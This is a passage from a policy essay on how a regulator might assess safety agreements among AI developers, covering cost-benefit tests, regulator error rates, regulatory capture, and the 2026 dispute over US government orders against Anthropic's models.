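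A legislature could make the same exception for catastrophic AI risks, which also threaten people whether or not they buy the product. It should probably count people abroad too, as Cleary Gottlieb wanted the CMA to do, because an engineered pathogen would spread across borders.

### A presumption that the contract stands

US energy law gives private contracts much more protection. The Federal Power Act requires wholesale electricity prices to be "just and reasonable", and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can replace prices that are not. But under the Mobile–Sierra doctrine, FERC must presume that a freely negotiated price meets this standard, and can change it only if the contract seriously harms the public.

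The doctrine takes its name from two cases the Supreme Court decided on the same day in 1956. In the Sierra case, a utility offered a customer a special low price to keep it from finding another supplier, and later complained that the price earned it too little. The Court held that the regulator could not rescue the utility just because it had made a bad bargain. But the regulator could act if the low price hurt the public, for example by leaving the utility unable to continue its service or by putting an excessive burden on its other customers.

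Half a century later, it was buyers who wanted to get out of their contracts. During the western energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, a public utility in Snohomish County, Washington, signed a nine-year contract with Morgan Stanley at $105 per megawatt-hour. Prices in the region had historically averaged $24, but short-term prices had peaked at $3,300. After the market calmed down, the utility asked FERC to change the contract, and FERC refused.

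An appeals court thought FERC should have checked whether the market was working properly when the two sides signed the contract, and whether the price was above marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity). The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) rejected both requirements in the Morgan Stanley case. It reasoned that buyers and sellers in this market are often sophisticated businesses that can negotiate a reasonable price, and that customers benefit in the long run when investors can rely on contracts.

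The justices still found two possible mistakes in FERC's analysis. FERC may have considered only whether customers' bills rose when the contract began, not whether they would pay too much later, after the market recovered. It also had to clarify whether a seller's illegal manipulation of the market had affected the contract, because the presumption would not apply if it had.

In 2010, in NRG Power Marketing v. Maine Public Utilities Commission, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the presumption to challenges by outsiders who, unlike the Snohomish utility, had not signed the contract. The case began with a settlement on how to pay New England's power plants for being available when needed. Only eight of the 115 parties in the negotiations opposed it. A clause in the settlement applied the serious-harm standard to later challenges to the prices.

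Eight of the nine justices held that the presumption also applies when someone who never signed the contract challenges its price. They left open whether the New England prices counted as contract prices. They thought the doctrine already protected outsiders, because FERC must reject a contract that seriously harms the consuming public. Justice John Paul Stevens disagreed because he saw no good reason to apply a rule meant to hold people to their own bargains against outsiders.

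Outsiders must meet a demanding standard, which one appeals court called "practically insurmountable". Bress, Gergen and Lim, who mention that description in *A Deal Is Still a Deal*, consider it an exaggeration because courts have let FERC change some contracts, including ones that would have jeopardised service to third parties. They represented electricity sellers in the Morgan Stanley litigation, so they had a reason to make the doctrine look moderate, but the cases they cite are real.

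The presumption that a negotiated agreement is fair would be a poor general rule for AI agreements. An electricity buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, so the price they agree on is some evidence of what is fair. Two developers who agree to skip a safety test both want to save money, and nobody in the negotiation wants the test.

Their agreement might also stand because the average harm looks small. Skipping the test costs 300 million people about one dollar each, and the justices wrote in the Morgan Stanley case that serious harm means more than "a small dent in the consumer's pocket". Whether the agreement stood would depend on whether the regulator considered the average loss or the accident itself. The useless delay would probably be allowed too.

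Routine pooling arrangements, such as agreements to exchange warnings about attacks, seldom hurt anyone, so a presumption makes more sense for them. A regulator could also borrow the exception for manipulation, so that companies lose the presumption if they hide a bad test result.

### A threshold for catastrophic risk

A test that adds up gains and losses treats a small chance of disaster like any other loss. A legislature might want to be more cautious about irreversible harm. It could, for example, tell the regulator to block any agreement that adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, however much the companies and their customers would gain.

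The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. An agreement that adds 0.4 points falls below it, even though it costs outsiders 120 on average, more than the 100 the companies gain by skipping the test. A threshold is therefore useful as an extra prohibition, but falling below it shouldn't be enough for approval. The regulator would also need to track the total across agreements, since ten of that size would together add about 4 points.

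| Test | Skip a test (society −200) | Useful delay (society +50) | Useless delay (society −70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to competition only | Stands, unless customers care about the test | Blocked | Blocked |
| Net public benefit | Blocked | Stands | Blocked |
| Fair share for customers | Stands, unless customers care about the test | Blocked, unless customers get at least half the added safety | Blocked |
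| Presumption for the contract | Uncertain | Stands | Probably stands |
| Catastrophe threshold of 0.5 points | Blocked | Needs a second test | Needs a second test |

The net-benefit test is the best main test because it is the only one that gives full weight to both the customers who wait and the people at risk. It looks perfect here partly because the column headings use the same sum, with every number known in advance. Adding a catastrophe threshold would be sensible. Whether the combination works in practice depends mostly on how well the regulator can estimate risk.

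### When experts disagree about the risk

The useful delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of losing 30,000 by 0.83 percentage points, which is its total cost of 250 divided by that loss.

| Reduction in risk | Benefit to people at risk | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 30 | −220 |
| 0.5 points | 150 | −100 |
| 0.83 points | 250 | 0 |
| 1 point | 300 | +50 |
| 2 points | 600 | +350 |

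The size of the accident matters just as much. The delay has to reduce the probability of an accident by 2.5 percentage points if the harm would be 10,000, but only by 0.25 points if it would be 100,000.

Suppose one expert thinks the delay removes 2 points and another thinks it removes 0.2. If the regulator trusts them equally, it should average their estimates rather than have them vote on whether to allow the delay, which would produce a tie. The average is 1.1 points, which makes the delay worth 80. A small chance of a large benefit can justify a delay that will probably prove unnecessary.

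Averaging experts' estimates gives companies a reason to find an expert whose estimate is unusually high. If nine experts say that a delay would not reduce the risk and the tenth says it would reduce it by 10 percentage points, the average reduction is 1 point and the delay passes. A regulator should therefore give more weight to estimates that it can check.

One way to estimate the risk is to break it into parts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable group tries to make a pathogen with the model, a 10% chance that the model gives them the help they lack, and a 50% chance that every other defence fails. Multiplying these gives a 1% risk. If the delay lets engineers remove all of that help, it cuts the risk by the full percentage point and is worthwhile. If they can remove only half, the delay cuts the risk by 0.5 points and leaves society 100 worse off.

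Experts can test how much help a model gives, although the other two figures would remain rough guesses. The regulator could ask for:

- the original test results, and access to the model so that an independent laboratory can repeat the test;
- the plan for fixing the flaw, with dates and a test that will show whether the fix worked;
- risk estimates that the companies' own staff wrote before the negotiations began;
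- evidence on how soon other developers will release a similar model.

The last item could reverse the answer, because the delay might increase the risk if a careless developer outside the agreement takes the lead. An increase of 0.5 points would leave society 400 worse off.

Few regulators could assess such evidence today. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release.

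### How accurate does the regulator have to be?

Even a mediocre regulator can be better than none. Suppose half of the agreements companies propose are like the skipped test, worth −200, and half are like the useful delay, worth +50. Allowing them all gives an average of −75 per agreement, while blocking them all gives 0.

Now suppose the regulator makes the wrong decision on a proportion e of the agreements, and is equally likely to get a good one or a bad one wrong:

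- Good agreements contribute ½ × 50 × (1 − e), or 25 − 25e.
- Bad agreements contribute ½ × (−200) × e, or −100e.
- The average result is 25 − 125e.

A perfect regulator gains 25 per agreement, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gains 12.5. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the gain is zero, so vetting is better than a ban only if the regulator is wrong less often than that. A regulator that decided by coin toss would average −37.5, which is worse than a ban but still better than allowing everything.

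The type of mistake matters too, because allowing a bad agreement does four times as much harm as blocking a good one. Suppose the regulator blocks 40% of the good agreements but allows only 5% of the bad ones. It is wrong 22.5% of the time, yet it gains 10 per agreement. With these figures, a regulator should be strict when it is unsure.

The advice changes if only one agreement in ten is bad. Allowing every agreement is then worth 25 per agreement, and vetting improves on that only if the regulator is wrong less than about 31% of the time. A ban would prevent a lot of useful cooperation. The one-in-ten rate is probably closer to the truth for exchanges of security warnings, while agreements to drop a precaution are likely to be bad much more often. The regulator could presume that exchanges of security warnings are lawful and demand proof for agreements to drop a precaution.

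No regulator of AI agreements exists, so nobody has measured how often one would make mistakes. The Dutch authority was probably wrong in the coal plant case and right in the chicken case, but two decisions are far too few to estimate an error rate.

The formula also leaves out agreements that companies never propose. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, argues that legal uncertainty does most of its harm by leading companies to narrow, delay or abandon their plans. Just Security reports that employees of some leading AI developers often name their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not cooperating more. If a regulator with a 10% error rate discouraged a quarter of the good agreements and none of the bad ones, the gain would fall from 12.5 to about 7. A regulator known to be strict might also discourage bad agreements, which would offset some of that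 loss.

### Should a competition agency weigh safety at all?

The member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel who objected to this argued that the agencies lack expertise and that other fashionable goals might follow. The EU's experience suggests that the second worry is reasonable. The European Commission's list of sustainability goals includes cutting pollution, but also ensuring a living income and helping people eat healthier food. Britain's guidance is narrower and covers only the environment, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance*. A law on AI agreements could likewise limit the regulator to considering severe physical harm and serious damage to essential services.

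Dividing the work could address the concern about expertise. A technical body could estimate how much an agreement changes the risk, a competition agency could estimate what customers lose, and the law could specify how to combine the two estimates. Defence agreements in the United States already involve both a sponsoring department and the antitrust authorities.

Many agreements make products safer without reducing competition, so there is no need to weigh one against the other. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that the two should not be mutually exclusive. That is right about shared warnings and most joint testing, but it is less helpful for judging an agreement to delay a product, because customers do lose something.

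Refusing to weigh safety also has a drawback, because an agency that considers only the customers' 150 treats the 300 at stake for everyone else as zero. Another member of the Chamber's panel would avoid the problem by regulating AI before release instead of relying on the companies to cooperate. That may well be better, but until such regulation exists, somebody has to decide about the agreements that companies propose. In the United States, Congress would need to authorize the agency to weigh safety, since the Supreme Court has ruled out most of this weighing under the Sherman Act.

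### Conditions that can rescue an agreement

A regulator can have an agreement's terms changed instead of accepting or rejecting it as it stands, and this often improves the result more than refining the risk estimate would.

The test should account for how long the delay lasts. If the loss of 250 comes from a six-month delay but engineers can fix the flaw in three months, a three-month limit cuts the loss to about 125. The delay then breaks even at 0.42 points of risk, half the previous figure. A limit can also make a severe restriction more acceptable. According to Travers Smith, the CMA accepts that companies might eliminate all competition "for a limited time" if this leads to a more sustainable and competitive market later. Test results for AI models also go out of date quickly. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every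 four months.

A delay is also worth little if one company secretly carries on. If cheating would destroy the whole benefit while customers still had to wait, the useful delay would be worthwhile only with a more than 83% chance of full compliance (250 ÷ 300). The regulator could require independent inspectors, records of how the companies use their computers, and protection for employees who report a breach.

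Membership should normally be open to any developer that meets published requirements. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) asked the US agencies not to enable collaborations among large companies that exclude smaller competitors, for example by abusing the standard-setting process. It has a stake because it invests in such competitors, but the danger exists. Some groups need to keep out companies with poor security, and an independent body could then decide who qualifies, so that members don't choose which rivals to admit. It would also help to include someone who represents outsiders. In a hypothetical example about insurers' standard terms, the European Commission counts the participation of a consumer association in the agreement's favour.

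Companies don't need to know each other's prices or customers to cooperate on safety. An independent evaluator can collect the details and tell the other companies only that a model has failed. Under the EU guidelines, competitors may also share a database of suppliers that pay living wages, as long as they don't have to buy only from those suppliers or reveal whom they buy from. AI developers could share technical signs of distillation in the same way, and each company would decide for itself whether to close an account.

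Finally, the regulator should ask whether a narrower agreement would be enough. Suppose the developers could release the model on time with its dangerous ability blocked. This would cost them and their customers 80 and remove 0.8 points of risk, so society would gain 160. With the full delay, society would gain only 50. Although the full delay passes the net-benefit test, the regulator should insist on the narrower agreement.

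Conditions add to the companies' costs. The companies already lose 100 from the useful delay and may abandon it if inspections cost them another 30. A regulator should therefore impose only the few conditions that matter most for the agreement in question.

### Applying the test to a pacing agreement

Under the one-year agreement imagined earlier, four companies would not train a larger model until an outside evaluator had tested the previous one. The agreement would probably fail a test that considered only competition. It would also have trouble in Europe. Colangelo (2024) finds a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards in the EU guidelines, but agreements that limit members' output of the products concerned do not count as standards.

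The net-benefit test is difficult here for a different reason. A broad agreement like this could cost companies and customers far more than one delayed model. If it cost 2,000, it would have to lower the probability of a 30,000 loss by 6.7 percentage points to break even, which seems implausible for a year of extra testing. For a 300,000 loss, the required reduction would be only 0.67 points. The agreement makes sense only if the disaster it might prevent is much larger than the accident in the earlier examples, so the companies should have to explain what disaster they mean and how the testing would prevent it.

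A regulator could reasonably approve a narrower version for six months. Training would stop only if a model failed a published test for a specific danger, and would resume once the company had fixed the problem. The regulator, not the companies, would choose the evaluator and set a deadline for its work, because a slow evaluator could turn a test into an indefinite pause. Companies could still improve their existing products, cut their prices and take more precautions than the agreement required. If a developer outside the agreement came close to catching up, the regulator would review it immediately.

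Felstead wants new US guidelines to explain when courts should weigh such a pause under the rule of reason. He also opposes any general exemption and wants conditions that prevent a safety agreement from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion. The narrower version would give a regulator something more definite to enforce than a promise to develop AI "more slowly".

### Applying it to a restricted model

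Suppose three developers agree to offer their best hacking models only to a joint list of trusted partners. As with Project Glasswing, people who use the partners' software would be safer, but companies left off the list would stay exposed for longer.

The fair-share test is easier to meet here than for a pacing agreement, because many of the developers' customers also use the software that the partners repair. The regulator would need to know how many serious flaws the partners had actually repaired, not just how many they had found. It would also need to know how soon attackers could get an equally strong model elsewhere, because if they could get one in two weeks, the restriction would mostly hurt honest companies.

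The developers have a fair argument for some agreement, since restricting one model does little good if a rival immediately sells another to anyone. But they need to agree only on minimum safeguards for release. Instead of using a joint list, each could choose its own partners under published criteria, so a company that one developer rejected could apply to the others.

The regulator could approve the minimum safeguards and refuse the joint list. It could also adopt Singh's proposed limit on Project Glasswing and stop partners from using early access to improve their commercial products, except to repair them. The restriction should end when a comparable model goes on general sale, because it would then deny defenders the tool without stopping attackers from getting a similar one.

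## How could the power be captured, and what would limit that?

The tests in the previous section assume a regulator that is trying to reach the right answer, even if it sometimes fails. But companies that need approval for their agreements would have a strong incentive to influence the regulator, as would rivals that want approval refused. A politician could also use the power to reward or punish a company. This political misuse is a separate danger from regulatory capture by companies, and some safeguards against capture make it worse.

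### Money, information and outlook

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article undermined the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures.

The theory depends on who has the most at stake. The two developers who want to skip a safety test could spend $10 million of their $100 million gain on persuading the regulator and still keep $90 million. The outsiders each stand to lose about a dollar, which is too little for any of them to hire a lobbyist.

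*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than the regulator, and a few of them hold most of the resources. A regulator reviewing an agreed delay would need to know how dangerous the model is, how long the repair will take and whether a narrower agreement would work. The developers could answer all three questions truthfully and still influence the decision by choosing which test results to send.

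Capture can happen without bad faith. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries such as finance, where even a well-meaning regulator may favour companies because it depends on them for specialised knowledge. They add that this may sometimes be the best result available, if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

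Officials can also come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. A regulator whose staff all believe that only a few careful developers can be trusted might approve in good faith an agreement that keeps other developers out. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to push for abolishing the new federal railroad commission. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older.

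Pressure would also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare companies, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI may threaten. Some of these groups might press a regulator to approve a long pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

The public argument about capture mostly concerns barriers to newcomers, as in Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark. In August 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain size (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Such exemptions answer part of the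 charge, but they would help less with a power to block agreements, because a small company's main worry may be that the regulator will approve a large competitor's deal.

### How much capture has anyone proved?

The evidence for regulatory capture is much weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often see who benefited from a regulation and conclude that the beneficiaries must have arranged it. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so scholars who reason this way will nearly always find capture. Olney's letter, which scholars have quoted for decades, proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to become friendly.

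Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Set out what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Some famous cases fall short of this standard. In 1927 US radio regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians commonly blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported the refusal too, because it kept costs down and protected reception.

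The standard may be too demanding. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that Carpenter and Moss themselves could not name a case that clearly meets it. Their closest example was the board that used to decide which airlines could fly which routes, and even there they thought the evidence was weaker than most people assume. Intent is hard to prove because companies seldom write it down.

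In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities, and said there was little evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true when they wrote, although better studies had begun to appear. They suspected most agencies suffer from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be but still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation, or with a completely new agency.

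It makes sense to require strong proof of capture before abolishing an agency. A legislature designing a new one needs less, since it can add safeguards without proving that capture would occur without them. But evidence is scarce, so nobody knows very precisely which safeguards work.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of those they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. These came up most often:

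- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss (15 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners (13);
- influence over academic research, for example through funding (10);
- information management, or withholding some facts and promoting others (9);
- the status of technology executives and engineers (7);
- influence over the media (7).

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. The majority worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. If the interviewees are right, the bigger danger is that a regulator of agreements would approve too much. But the figures measure opinions, not instances of influence, and showing interviewees a list probably affected what they mentioned. The interviews also took place before the events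 of 2026, when several developers asked for regulation and for freedom to cooperate.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances, but they do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that came from a collection shared among researchers, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles, which were chosen more systematically. They also count breaking existing laws as a mechanism of capture. Such lawbreaking may be serious, but it is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if it changes what the regulator does.

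Another worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 AI policy questions. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others. Governments, universities and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of capture through public comments alone.

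That is reassuring about public comments, but companies also meet officials in private. The study also left out reports attached to comments, where a company might put its longest technical material. And unlike in an ordinary request for comments, in a review of agreements only the companies would have the test results, so nobody else could cite them.

### Why the direction of mistakes matters

Capture changes which mistakes a regulator makes, and this can matter more than how many it makes. In the previous section's mix of proposals, half the agreements benefit society by 50 and the other half harm it by 200. The first three regulators below each make the wrong decision in 10% of all cases.

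| Regulator | Good agreements blocked | Bad agreements allowed | Average result per agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both mistakes equally often | 10% | 10% | +12.5 |
| Errs only by refusing | 20% | 0% | +20 |
| Errs only by approving | 0% | 20% | +5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | −75 |
| Approves every bad agreement and blocks half the good ones | 50% | 100% | −87.5 |

A regulator that leans towards the companies achieves a quarter as much as one that leans the other way. If it approves everything, the result is the same as having no regulator and no other law. The result is even worse if it approves whatever the largest developers want but blocks useful agreements among their smaller rivals, such as a plan to share the cost of safety tests.

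Immunity from antitrust law makes capture more dangerous. If lawsuits would otherwise stop 40% of the bad agreements and none of the good ones, society would average −35 without a regulator. A regulator whose approval prevented those lawsuits would do net harm, and so be strongly captured, once it approved more than 60% of the bad agreements, even if it never blocked a good one.

### When politicians misuse the power

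An elected government is entitled to change policy. One study that Moss and Carpenter discuss found that political appointees measurably changed how US mine safety rules were enforced, beyond any influence from the industry. A president who opposed all pacing agreements might be making a mistake, but treating every company alike would not be favouritism. The power is misused when a company's treatment depends on something other than its agreement, such as whether its executives have criticised the president.

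Some court-tested evidence suggests that the government has used its powers to retaliate against an AI developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, writing that the record "strongly suggests" that the government's stated reasons were a pretext for unlawful retaliation (Breaking Defense, *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*, 2026). In August she ruled that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed sweeping penalties based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the administration's views (Fortune, 2026). These are a trial judge's conclusions, but they rest on evidence that both sides could contest.

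The motive for the government's next move against the company is less clear. On June 12, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind the order.

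The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous Fable was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts, neither of which outsiders could check. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past the model's safeguards and make a working cyber weapon. He said the government acted only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

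Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Wall Street Journal reported that concerns from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also builds competing models. Amazon may have found something alarming and reported it, as a responsible partner should. Still, a regulator that acts on a warning from a company with several interests should say who gave the warning and let the accused company answer it.

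Some commentators suspected that the June order was further retaliation. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, which suggests a wider concern about strong models. The order and its effects are established, but retaliation is only an allegation in this case, and the ruling on the Pentagon's designation does not prove it.

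The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. These commitments may be sensible, but Anthropic accepted them while its best products were off the market, so they are poor evidence of what a fair review would have required.

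Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis but wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. A Harvard Law Review essay doubted that export-control law fitted at all. The order concerned two models, not an agreement, but a disapproval power with equally vague standards would risk the same problems. The government might approve a friendly company's agreement in a week but delay a critic's with repeated requests for information.

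Pressure on officials can also lead to an approval. Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division before Omeed Assefi, left after less than a year. Semafor reported that she was removed after lobbyists in the president's political movement went over the heads of the antitrust staff to press for dropping a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. The department settled the case in 2026. Critics called the terms too generous, while Assefi said he was very proud of the settlement and remarked that "lobbyists weren't created in 2025". The explanation for Slater's departure comes from a press report, and it does not prove that lobbying caused the settlement.

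### Letting outsiders see and object

To limit capture, the regulator could publish each agreement, the comments on it, a record of every meeting and the reasons for its decision. Outsiders could then compare similar cases and ask why one company had to meet a condition that another avoided. In case studies summarised by Moss and Carpenter, Steven Croley found that public notice and comment help weaker groups keep up with companies that would watch the agency anyway. Publicity can also push politicians to act. In 1980, after national coverage of the contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a toxic waste cleanup law over the chemical industry's vehement objections.

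Publishing the documents doesn't help if nobody reads them or if the published reasons are not the real ones. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies can answer an objection without acting on it, though they may have had good reasons to reject those comments.

If only the companies can appeal a regulator's decisions, courts will review only refusals, and a regulator that dislikes losing in court will tend to approve agreements. Letting outsiders challenge approvals would correct this. But US federal courts generally grant standing, the right to bring a case, only to those who can show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. A rival that is losing customers can usually show one, but someone who shares a 1% risk of a disaster with the rest of the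 country may not be able to, so the people with the most at stake could have the weakest right to sue. Rivals might also sue just to delay a useful agreement, which is a reason to set short deadlines.

The government could set up a **public advocate**, an office whose only job is to argue for people who have no part in the agreements. It would have its own budget and access to the regulator's files. Many US states have such offices for electricity customers. According to Moss and Carpenter, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found that consumer representation works best when the representatives have a common purpose, expertise and public legitimacy.

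The common-purpose condition would be hard to meet for AI, because a delay that protects the people at risk would hurt customers, and one advocate could not argue fully for both. It would probably be better for the office to represent only people exposed to physical harm, since large customers and rivals can pay for their own lawyers. Even then, a hostile government could cut the office's budget or appoint an advocate who never objects.

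### Dividing and limiting the power

**The law could require the regulator to get a court order before blocking an agreement.** Federal judges serve for life and do not depend on one industry, so they are harder for companies or politicians to pressure. Judge Lin issued an injunction within weeks of Anthropic's lawsuit, whereas no judge reviewed the June order before it took effect.

Requiring a court order to block an agreement protects companies from an unfair refusal, but it doesn't prevent an improper approval, because a captured regulator would not go to court. The shipping regulator has brought few court cases, which shows that an agency may rarely use such a power even when nobody has proved capture. A reasonable compromise would require a judge's approval only for blocks that last longer than a few weeks. Outsiders would also need a way to challenge an approval before the same judge.

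**Expiry dates.** Approvals that expire quickly also limit capture, because companies have to win again, perhaps before different officials. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, also in Moss and Carpenter's book, argue that regular review of past decisions makes capture more expensive for this reason. But renewal can become a routine that only the companies' lawyers attend. Each renewal also gives politicians another chance to demand a favour. Published renewal criteria and a right to a decision by a fixed date would reduce that risk.

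Splitting the review between a technical body and a competition agency with separate mandates would also make capture harder if an agreement needed approval from both. Economists have argued that dividing information between regulators makes collusion with either one less rewarding.

The regulator in the earlier example makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time and gains nothing on average. If two such agencies judged the whole agreement independently and both had to approve it, only 4% of bad agreements would pass, but 36% of good ones would fail. The average result would rise from 0 to 12. The improvement disappears if the agencies always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same company's tests or answer to the same president. McCarty's work also suggests that splitting scarce experts between two agencies leaves both more dependent on the industry.

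Separate enforcers have been useful. After the Justice Department settled its case against Live Nation, a group of states continued the case without needing the department's permission, and in April 2026 a federal jury found that the company had broken antitrust law. An AI law that let one federal approval cancel every state's right to sue would remove this protection.

### Who works for the regulator

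**Limits on job-switching.** An official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to block its agreements. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how serious this problem was in 2024, but several expected it to grow once regulation began. One expected that companies would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

Existing US rules mostly restrict former officials' lobbying, not their employment. Former federal officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific case they personally and substantially worked on, and many senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. They can still take a job at the company and advise colleagues behind the scenes. A stronger rule could bar senior reviewers, for perhaps two years, from working for any company whose agreement they had judged, and the government could pay them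 during that time.

The evidence does not justify a very long ban on officials joining companies they have regulated. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who did this, but they treat it as grounds for suspicion, not proof. A strict ban could also keep the people who understand the models best out of government. Some officials who hope to move to industry may even be tougher regulators, because they want a reputation for expertise.

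Having independent engineers on staff who can test models would also help a regulator resist capture. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared several US agencies and found that those responsible for food, drugs and public health had kept more independence from industry than the agency that oversees gun dealers. He attributed this partly to the scientific expertise they had built up. The agencies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

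Regulators would find it hard to pay for such staff because developers offer much higher salaries. Wei and colleagues report that companies sometimes fund technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer told them that more technical expertise can make the strictest regulation less likely. This may be because the experts prevent bad rules, or because they bring the industry's outlook with them. A regulator could reduce the risk of industry influence by paying its staff from public funds and asking one team to argue against each proposed approval.

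### Active supervision

US antitrust law already has a rule for when a state government lets private businesses restrict competition. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court considered a California law that let wine producers set the prices at which wholesalers sold their wine. The state enforced the prices but never checked whether they were reasonable. The Court refused to exempt the system from federal antitrust law, describing it as private price fixing under a "gauzy cloak of state involvement". It held that an exemption requires both a clearly stated state policy and active supervision by the state.

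*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) concerned a regulator controlled by members of the trade it regulated. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth whitening in shopping centres and salons, the board sent letters telling those businesses to stop. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the trade needs outside supervision. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. It is not enough that officials could have intervened.

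These cases concern state governments, but Congress could write a similar rule into a law on AI agreements. If the signatories of the White House accord then created a standards body and the regulator approved it, the companies would keep their protection from lawsuits only as long as officials reviewed each important standard themselves.

The rule also affects what should happen when a deadline passes. In a 1992 case about title insurance, the Supreme Court held that price schedules did not gain immunity from lawsuits merely because states could have rejected them but didn't. An AI agreement could take effect after a short wait but have no immunity until an official had examined it. Companies could start quickly, and a regulator's inaction could not take away anyone's right to sue.

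The active supervision rule mainly tests whether officials did the work, so it catches absent supervisors more easily than biased ones. A captured regulator can hold hearings, read every page and still approve a bad agreement.

### Secrets

Most of these safeguards depend on information, but filings that describe working jailbreaks or unfixed flaws have to stay partly secret. That secrecy also helps a captured or vindictive regulator. In June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem, and the public got two incompatible summaries.

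If the public can read an agreement's terms but not its technical details, somebody outside the regulator still needs to check them. A judge could do this with the help of a public advocate with security clearance, who could challenge the companies' account without making the details public. The US court that reviews intelligence surveillance has worked in a similar way since 2015, when Congress provided for cleared outside lawyers to assist it in important cases. A cleared advocate still can't ask the public for advice, and depends on officials to hand over the right files.

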